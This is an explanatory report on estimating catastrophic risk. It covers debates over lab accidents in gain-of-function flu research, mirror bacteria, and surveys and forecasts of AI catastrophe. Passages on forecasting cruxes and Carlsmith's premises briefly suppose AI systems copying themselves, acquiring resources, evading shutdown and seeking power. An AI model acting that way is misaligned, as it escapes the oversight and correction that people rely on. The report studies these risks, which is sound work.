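An accident can also bypass every laboratory safeguard. In 2014 workers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent anthrax, Ebola and H5N1 samples out of high-security laboratories in three separate incidents. They thought the anthrax and Ebola samples were no longer infectious, and they did not know the third sample contained H5N1, so the recipients had no reason to take precautions. Fouchier answered in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* that none of these incidents had infected anyone, so it was unclear how they should change his figures. That is a fair point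 about the infection rate, but the incidents still show that his safeguards cover only accidents inside his own building.

Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that quarantine and the other measures should get some credit, and left it to impartial assessors to decide how much. They also cited the formula for argument failure from Ord and colleagues, and Fouchier's result is an ideal case for it. Say there is one chance in 100 that his calculation is badly wrong and that the right answer is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, one in 10,000. Then the risk is at least

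1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a million per year,

which is more than 30,000 times what he calculated. To believe in 33 billion years, one would have to be almost certain that no safeguard had a weakness he had missed.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate isn't tiny, so the same correction barely affects it. The estimate could still be too high, because they made no allowance for the extra protection at laboratories like Fouchier's, and their upper figures combine the highest chance of spread with the highest death rate.

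### Counting every laboratory

Lynn Klotz, a biosafety specialist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, thought that one laboratory was the wrong thing to measure. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, worked out the chance that at least one infected worker would carry a virus out of any of *n* laboratories in *y* years:

*E* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(*yn*),

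where *P* is the chance for one laboratory in one year. For 30 laboratories working for ten years, the results were:

| Chance per laboratory-year | Source of the figure | Chance of at least one escape in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | US accident records | 45% |
| 0.02% | Klotz's guess for a very careful laboratory | 5.8% |
| 0.0001% | Fouchier | 0.03% |

Klotz then took Fouchier's figure, the lowest of the three, and gave each escape a 10% chance of causing a pandemic that kills 140 million people. The expected deaths come to

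0.0003 × 0.1 × 140 million = 4,200

for all 30 laboratories, or 14 per laboratory per year. Klotz remarked that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 14 people a year, much as Kent had argued about the Brookhaven collider.

But Klotz used only Fouchier's estimate for infections, not his estimate for spread. Fouchier put the chance of spread at no more than 3 in 100,000, while Klotz used 10%. With Fouchier's figure, the expected deaths for the whole programme fall from 4,200 to about one, so his own numbers don't support the argument that the research is too dangerous. Klotz did have grounds for rejecting Fouchier's figure for spread, since an escaped infection is by definition one that the laboratory has failed to catch.

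Fouchier saw no reason to assume 30 laboratories, because by his count just over a handful had made bird flu more transmissible through the air, all of them with strict safety rules. He complained that Klotz had given no rationale for the 10%. He also mocked a side calculation about what "once in a million years" means, saying he hoped to finish his research a bit sooner than that.

He conceded to Lipsitch and Inglesby that his factor of ten for better equipment and training was an assumption that needed more analysis. He also conceded that no vaccine was readily available for some bird flu strains, and that no biosafety measure could stop somebody from deliberately taking a virus out, though he said his laboratory had security measures he could not describe. He did not give a new estimate. Without the factor of ten, his estimate would have fallen from 33 billion years to 3.3 billion, which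 would hardly have changed the argument.

Klotz replied in comments to the NSABB, which appear in the same file as the Foundation for Vaccine Research's *Where Should the Red Lines Be Drawn* (2015). He and Fouchier had counted different things. Klotz had included all research covered by the funding pause, including work on SARS-type viruses, and had doubled the number of American projects to allow for other countries. Fouchier had counted only laboratories doing experiments like his. Klotz had cited two studies that supported the 10% figure.

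### Does a huge death toll win every argument?

Fouchier complained that "apocalyptic scenarios" had harmed the debate, and cited a 2014 essay by the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale and the philosopher Don Howard. Imperiale had served on the NSABB when it reviewed the ferret papers. The three described an "apocalyptic fallacy", in which somebody imagines consequences so terrible that, however improbable, they outweigh any benefit. Such an argument could stop any invention. They called it "meaningless in the absence of objective numbers", in a passage that appears in Technology Liberation Front's *Regarding the Use of Apocalyptic Rhetoric in Policy Debates* (2014). They added that physicists had switched on the Large Hadron Collider and "we are still here", though survival is weak evidence that the collider was safe.

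The objection works against anyone who treats the harm as infinite, but two months later Lipsitch and Inglesby supplied numbers, all of them finite. Flu pandemics have happened several times, so part of the calculation is based on past pandemics. If their probability had been a billion times smaller, their expected deaths would have been below one and the argument would have failed. Klotz defended the figure of 140 million deaths as a combination of things that had already happened. The 2009 pandemic infected about 20% of the world, and H5N1 killed about half of its known victims, five times the death rate Klotz had assumed.

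Howard rejects the numbers as well. In a blog post, *Apocalyptomania*, he writes that one-of-a-kind events have no data and no tested theory behind them, so any probability is "blind guessing" and an analyst can get whatever answer he likes. He has made similar objections to fears about the collider and about AI. The gap of 40 million between two calculations based on the same records gives him some support. But in the essay he co-wrote, he demanded objective numbers from the critics, which no critic could provide if such numbers can't exist. His objection is also stronger for some of the numbers here than for others. Researchers can count infected workers, even if they count badly, but the death rate of a virus that nobody has caught is much closer to a guess.

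Lipsitch also answered that the experiments should be compared with safer flu research that the same money could fund, which would also produce knowledge and unexpected discoveries. In the comments to the NSABB, he compared the experiments to an antibiotic that causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A doctor might well give it to a patient who would otherwise die of an infection, but not if another drug worked as well without harming the liver. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, had already drawn the same rule from the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments, which permits a risk to life only if safer means cannot achieve the same benefit. As *Gain-of-Function Research* explains, they knew the code was written for research on human subjects but thought its reasoning applied to anyone an experiment might endanger.

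Supporters said the ferret experiments helped health officials decide which bird flu strains to worry about. The CDC had sent teams to Cambodia after finding some of the mutations there. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began, so nobody could tell whether the mutations improved the predictions. One mutation on the watch list was missing from the virus that caused the 2009 pandemic.

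Fouchier was now arguing that his viruses were probably less contagious and less deadly in people than critics feared, which would make the experiments safer but also less useful for identifying dangerous strains. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a case in which a quarter of the viruses from such experiments were dangerous to people and the rest were weak. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, which is still high, but officials who relied on the results would focus on the wrong strain three times out of four. Fouchier answered that ferrets could teach scientists how flu travels through the air without predicting exactly what it would do in people, just as mice have taught them about immunity. That is a better defense of the science than of using particular mutations as warning signs.

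He also argued that, regardless of his safeguards, nature is far more likely than a laboratory to cause the next flu pandemic, because natural ones occur about once every 30 years. The difference is enormous if his own estimates are right, but much smaller by Lipsitch and Inglesby's, which give ten laboratories together a 0.1% to 1.2% chance of causing a pandemic each year, compared with about 3% for nature. At the top of that range, the experiments would raise the chance of a flu pandemic by more than a third.

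### Gryphon Scientific measures the change in risk

While the pause was in force, the US National Institutes of Health hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. Casagrande (2016), who led the work, said in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that the team could not rigorously assess absolute risk because it had almost no data on how often people make mistakes in biology laboratories. Most accidents there begin with a human error, such as a spill, a cut or a badly fitted respirator. The team had to borrow error rates from other industries.

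Gryphon therefore compared the risks of altered viruses with those of natural ones. If workers spill both equally often, the unknown rate of spills cancels out when one risk is divided by the other. Casagrande gave the example of a seasonal flu strain altered to evade people's existing immunity. An accident with it would be two to three times as likely to escape local control and might kill ten times as many people, so the risk is 20 to 30 times that of the unaltered strain.

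A ratio like this can show that an experiment needs better precautions, but not whether anyone should do it, because 30 times a tiny risk may still be tiny. To judge that, somebody would have to decide how much risk was acceptable with a natural virus, and nobody had. Casagrande thought that much of the quarrel came from the lack of such a standard. The team had first used the 1918 pandemic virus for comparison, but then found that many people now had some protection against it because they had caught a related flu in 2009. That made the 1957 pandemic virus the riskier of the two. When the team used the 1957 virus for comparison instead, making a virus more contagious no longer seemed to add much risk.

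The draft report did contain one absolute estimate, which Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, took apart. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 laboratories, mostly studying seasonal flu, over 20 years. It supposed that three had happened without anyone reporting them. Its models gave an infection a 2% chance of starting a local outbreak and a local outbreak a 20% chance of becoming a pandemic, so

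3 / 20 years × 2% × 20% = 0.0006 per year,

or once in about 1,700 years for all 100 laboratories. Gryphon gave a range of 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz called the three infections a guess, and so they were, but three is also what the rule of three allows after a clean record. If the laboratories had reported every infection, the figure would be an upper bound. Since people often mistake a laboratory infection for ordinary flu, the true number could have been higher.

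Klotz also used Gryphon's figures to estimate the risk from altered bird flu. Infections should be rarer in the stricter laboratories that handle it, and he put the chance of a pandemic at one in 5.6 million per laboratory-year. That is about 560 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure and 6,000 times higher than Fouchier's. Klotz assumed that such a virus would kill 5% of those infected and calculated 16 expected deaths per laboratory-year. He still wanted a ban. He suspected that Gryphon's two-step model of spread understated the risk by up to a factor of 50. The estimate may also have been too low because the 2% and 20% were for seasonal flu, to which many people are partly immune.

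All these calculations covered only accidents. Casagrande reported that if a thief or a malicious insider secretly infected one member of the public every 50 to 200 years, the risk would match that from accidents. An infected member of the public is more dangerous than an infected lab worker because nobody is watching for symptoms.

### What the numbers did to policy

The government imposed the pause two months before Lipsitch and Inglesby published their calculation, so the calculation did not cause it. Similar estimates were already circulating, and demand for a quantitative assessment helped lead to Gryphon's study. The NSABB (2016) used that study in its May 2016 recommendations on how to review such experiments. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review of each proposal, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The rules applied to altered germs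 that were "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent". They set no maximum for the probability of an accident or for expected deaths.

COVID-19 then brought a dispute over whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, a 2023 editorial, admits that scientists had never resolved the original controversy. Mills (2025), in *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, argues that scientists had kept the debate among themselves for years and had to face their own failures.

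In May 2024 the White House published a new policy that covered more germs and again described the risky experiments in words rather than numbers. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, a deadline they missed. The order lists the kinds of change to a germ that count as dangerous, such as making it more contagious or resistant to treatment. It too sets no numerical limit, so it applies in the same way whether an accident is expected once in 1,000 years or once in 33 billion.

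### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which did not exist. Many of life's molecules can take two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but living things use only one form of each. The proteins in every known organism, for example, are made of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it. The scientists feared it could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through many ecosystems. They thought building one would take at least a decade.

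The group did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe from mirror bacteria. No mirror bacterium existed, so there were no infected workers to count and no outbreaks to fit a model to. An estimate would have required multiplying guesses at the probability that the organism could find enough food, infect a person, survive outdoors and spread, and all four may depend on the same poorly understood biology. The group instead recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe.

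That recommendation depends less on a precise estimate of the risk than a decision about flu research does. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can make them without building a living mirror cell, and the scientists did not want to stop that work. If a safer method provides nearly all the benefit, even a small chance of disaster is a good reason to avoid the dangerous one. Lipsitch had made the same argument about the ferret experiments, but the two sides in that debate disagreed about how much the safer methods could achieve.

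## Surveys, forecasting panels and models of AI catastrophe

Unlike the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria, AI experts often give a probability of catastrophe. They do so although no AI system has ever caused a global catastrophe and they disagree about how one might. They call a person's estimate p(doom), and collecting these estimates has become a small field of research. Organisers have surveyed thousands of AI researchers, paid good forecasters to debate specialists, and recently asked AI models. Typical answers from experts and forecasters range from about one in a thousand to one in four. Much of that variation comes from differences in whom the organisers asked and which disaster they asked about.

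### Thousands of AI researchers

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Its *FAQ* lists other rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2024. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 1,321 of the 2023 participants gave a probability for "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The question had no deadline. Disempowerment, meaning that people lose control of their own future, need not kill anyone.

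The researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. They differ because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so neither average describes a view most of the researchers shared.

Other participants received slightly different questions:

| What AI might do | Answers | Median | Mean |
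|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

A disaster caused by losing control of AI cannot be more likely than a disaster caused by AI advances in general, because the general category includes it. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high, as it had been in 2022. Nobody saw more than one of these questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. People also favour round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when opinions differ only a little, and the means are closer together. Still, naming a particular route to disaster seems to have made disaster look more likely.

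About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part. A reader who commented on Grace's summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI were less likely to open the questionnaire. A 15% response rate is not unusual for a survey sent to so many people, but that doesn't show what the other 85% think.

AI researchers seldom name extinction when asked an open question about their worries. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. A team read thousands of written answers and found mostly more immediate social concerns. That is compatible with a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction, since someone can think extinction has one chance in 20 and still mention misinformation first.

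### A tournament about 2100

AI researchers know about AI but have no proven skill at predicting the future. Superforecasters do, at least for questions that resolve within months or a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute combined the two kinds of expertise in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens and tried to persuade one another.

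Nobody can pay a forecaster in 2022 for being right about 2100. The institute therefore gave bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what the other participants would say. It counted an event as a catastrophe if more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The median estimates for 2100 were as follows:

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
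|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is rather than about AI.

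The specialists were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously. One reader of the tournament report pointed out that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The people who stayed may have been those who found the subject most important.

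### Percentages or odds?

The institute ran a separate experiment on college graduates that raises doubts about all such figures. When it asked for the chance of extinction as a percentage, the graduates gave answers of a few per cent. When it asked for odds instead, and showed the odds of some rare events for comparison, the typical answer was nearly a million times lower, equivalent to a drop from 5% to about 1 in 20 million.

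The format and the examples changed together, so it is hard to say which mattered more, though both probably pushed answers in the same direction. People are used to seeing percentages between about 5 and 95, as in election forecasts, and may use 1% to mean "almost impossible". They usually see odds when reading about lotteries and lightning. When people have no settled opinion about extinction, their answers depend mostly on how the question is asked.

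Discussing the result, a member of the institute's staff guessed that tournament participants were less affected, because most specialists already had a view and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would leave the specialists' 3% uncertain by a factor of 1,000. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts" about very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures might be too high or too low.

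### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why careful people disagreed so much about the risk from AI. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about AI. It found the worried group through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried specialist spent 31.

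The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

The participants then looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Because they thought it so unlikely, they did not expect to change their minds much. The institute weighted each possible answer by its probability and calculated that one of the top cruxes would, on average, narrow a gap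 of more than 20 percentage points by only about one point.

The groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and counted huge falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Their main disagreement was about timing. The worried group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

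The two groups' dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Neither starting point is specific to AI, and tests of AI systems before 2030 are unlikely to settle which is the better guide.

### Carlsmith's six premises

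The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the path to an AI catastrophe into steps and multiplied their probabilities, as Martin Hellman had done for nuclear war, in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered AI systems that can make plans and carry them out with great skill, and gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

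| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
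| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% the following year. Small changes to the probability of each premise can produce a rise that large. Raising every probability by ten percentage points, with the last one capped at 100%, would bring the product to about 13%, while lowering them all by ten points would bring it to 1.6%. When outside reviewers filled in their own probabilities, the results ran from far below 0.01% to more than 75%.

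One objection is that breaking the estimate into steps lowers it. Few people like to assign 99% to a controversial premise, and modest doubts about each of six premises multiply into a large doubt about the conclusion. Even if every step is right, the chain gives the risk from only one route to disaster and leaves out others, such as people using AI to make a pathogen. Its advantage is that a critic can say which premise is wrong, which isn't possible when someone simply answers "5%".

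In May 2025 Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", his term for the chance of losing control of a very powerful AI, before building one. His own estimate was about 90%. He hoped that companies agreeing on a number would push governments towards common safety rules. The physicists at Los Alamos could compare energy gained with energy lost, but no equally reliable equations exist for how an AI system behaves, so a Compton constant would depend mostly on assumptions.

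### The expert panel of 2026

Estimates from 2022 and 2023 are out of date because AI has improved so much since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer estimates from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked them for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

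It also asked the panel to assume in turn that AI progress up to 2030 was slow or rapid. In the slow case, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid case, it can match or beat the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median answers were:

| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
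| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the smaller figures imply many expected deaths. Ten per cent of humanity is more than 800 million people, so a 0.3% chance of at least that many deaths by 2030 means at least 2.4 million expected deaths. Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate for a flu laboratory was 1.4 million expected deaths a year.

For 2050 and 2100, the experts thought a catastrophe would be five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. They argued that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But a conditional forecast does not isolate a cause. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) gives the example of a bad economy that might help the opposition win an election and then continue, even though the opposition's victory did nothing to cause it. Similarly, hostility between great powers could both speed up AI and make a disastrous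 war more likely. Slowing AI down would then reduce the risk by less than the factor of five suggests.

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. In the tournament, superforecasters had given far lower figures than the specialists for disasters on a global scale, but they do not give low figures for every kind of harm from AI.

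People who work on preventing an AI catastrophe give higher estimates. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34% and the range was 5% to 95%.

The organisers had invited leading figures in AI safety, and people who think a catastrophe won't happen rarely make a career of preventing one. One critic added that the invitations favoured a particular school of thought and that the reading list promoted its concerns. The organisers replied that many people probably answered before reading the list. Respondents also interpreted the question in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another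 would not count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. The question did not mention AI, and at least one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

### AI models as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began to publish forecasts by AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public web page that reports the median forecast of four leading models. At the launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week each model searches the web, reads what it finds, and submits a probability with a short justification, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

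AIRO defines catastrophe in almost the same way as the expert panel, as the death of at least 10% of the population with AI as the immediate cause. On 10 September the median forecasts were 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times the experts' figures. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

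The argument for taking these forecasts seriously is that AI models have become good at forecasting. In July 2026 one of them matched superforecasters on the institute's own test, which uses questions that resolve fairly soon. No one knows whether that skill extends to forecasting a catastrophe in 2100. When the institute tested models in about 2025, they did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought models still trailed the best human forecasters. The median also comes from only four models made by two companies, so it depends a good deal on how those companies train them.

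A much larger study, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), appeared in November 2026. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' 2023 question word for word. Each model gave a probability, a range, the most likely cause and a brief explanation, without web access. Kauk repeated every request five times because a single answer from a model is fairly unreliable.

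The models' median estimate was 10%, and estimates from the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Estimates from the researchers who answered the same question in 2023 varied five times as much. Loss of control over AI was listed as the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, produced higher estimates, typically 7% for the cheapest and 13% for the most expensive.

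But averaging the answers of 241 models makes the errors peculiar to each model about 16 times smaller (the square root of 241) without reducing the errors they share. The shared errors are probably large, since the models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk therefore thinks the 10% is unlikely to be an independent judgement, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

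### Why the figures don't line up

It is tempting to put all these results in a single ranking, from optimists to pessimists:

| Who answered | What might happen | By | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 sceptics, 2023 | AI causes existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or disempowerment | no limit | 5% |
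| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 5% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | AI causes extinction or disempowerment | no limit | 10% |
| AIRO, 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 12.3% |
| 11 worried specialists, 2023 | AI causes existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |

Few rows describe the same event. A disaster that kills 10% of people is usually far short of extinction, and permanent disempowerment might kill nobody. Someone who expects AI to take control peacefully could therefore agree with both the expert panel's 5% and the safety leaders' 25%.

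*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Their estimates are far higher than the panel's 0.3% mostly because the survey set a lower threshold for catastrophe. It counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, about five times the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025. The panel's answers about its own $100 billion event imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031.

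A forecast for one deadline also can't be converted to another by simple scaling, because forecasters don't expect the risk to be the same each year. AIRO's forecasts imply an average risk of about 0.28% a year from 2031 to 2050, and half that in the following half-century. The sceptics of 2023 spread the risk over a thousand years. A figure with no deadline, like the AI researchers' 5%, could correspond to almost any figure for 2100 up to 5%.

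Assumptions matter as much. The same panel of experts gave 2% or 10% for 2100, depending only on how fast they were told to assume AI would improve. Two people who disagree only about the speed of progress could therefore give estimates that differ fivefold, and a reader couldn't tell why from the numbers alone.

Who is asked can matter more than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys and the format was different, but the researchers who ran the comparison also pointed out that the audience had chosen to come.

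Some of these problems shrink when the same people judge both a risk and how much of it they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of American national security professionals, in which a majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to lead the world in AI. Someone who uses percentages loosely probably does so in both answers, so the effect may cancel out, much as the unknown rate of spills did when Gryphon compared two viruses. The comparison still depends on who took part, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and which Tegmark co-founded, supported the survey.

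### How good have the forecasters been?

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters did so by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems did much better than either group had predicted on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

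The best-known miss concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's strongest school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard there in July 2025. Three years earlier, the superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and the specialists had put it at 8.6%.

How much should this change anyone's estimate of extinction? Suppose you had trusted the two groups equally. The specialists gave the actual result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so your trust should now be split 79 to 21 in the specialists' favour. Your estimate of extinction caused by AI, as a weighted average of their figures, then moves from

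0.50 × 3% + 0.50 × 0.38% ≈ 1.7%

to

0.79 × 3% + 0.21 × 0.38% ≈ 2.4%.

Even this modest change assumes that being right about a mathematics contest is a sign of being right about extinction.

Forecasts of AI progress have continued to miss. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own, with what happened. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Those who expected too much were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they didn't overestimate by much.

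AI forecasters make the same mistake. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. This casts some doubt on AIRO's forecasts of catastrophe, which depend partly on how fast AI will improve.

These errors arguably count against the lowest estimates of risk. The expert panel thought that rapid progress would make a catastrophe five times as likely, so anyone who accepts that link and has underestimated the speed of progress has reason to raise their estimate. The sceptics of 2023 also relied on the world changing slowly. Some forecasters with excellent records, including a team called Samotsvety, were already more worried than the average superforecaster. In a discussion of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one reader suggested that Samotsvety's members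 may have spent longer on the subject and known more about the technology, but warned that the two sets of forecasts were hard to compare directly.

But predicting AI's abilities is different from predicting its effects on the world. Todd points out that most forecasters underestimated the technology but correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The sceptics also doubted that AI systems would develop dangerous goals, that killing everyone would be easy, and that society would fail to react, and a gold medal in mathematics is not evidence about any of these. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between the tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and the size of their long-run estimates.

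The record therefore weakens the case for low estimates that depend on slow progress, but has little effect on the others. Most of the questions that the sceptics and the worried group chose in 2023 will have answers by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute has not settled how much to trust whichever group does better on them when it makes forecasts about 2100.

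## The public dispute over a 10% chance of extinction from AI

A forecasting panel has to define the disaster and set a deadline before anyone answers, but a well-known person talking to a reporter or posting on social media can give a number without doing either. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote that he thought AI had more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. His post set off an argument about how large the danger is and whether anyone should put a number on it.

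### Who had said what

People who build or study AI had been giving figures for years. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* and Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, collect many of them:

| Who | Figure | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years |
| Hinton, April 2024 | more than 50% | "the existential threat" |
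| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | p(doom) |
| Emmett Shear, briefly head of OpenAI | 5–50% | p(doom) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | 70% | p(doom) |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | p(doom) |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | none | p(doom) is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

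Only Hinton gave both a clear event and a deadline for his 10%. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, so Musk's 20% and Amodei's 25% may be estimates of different outcomes.

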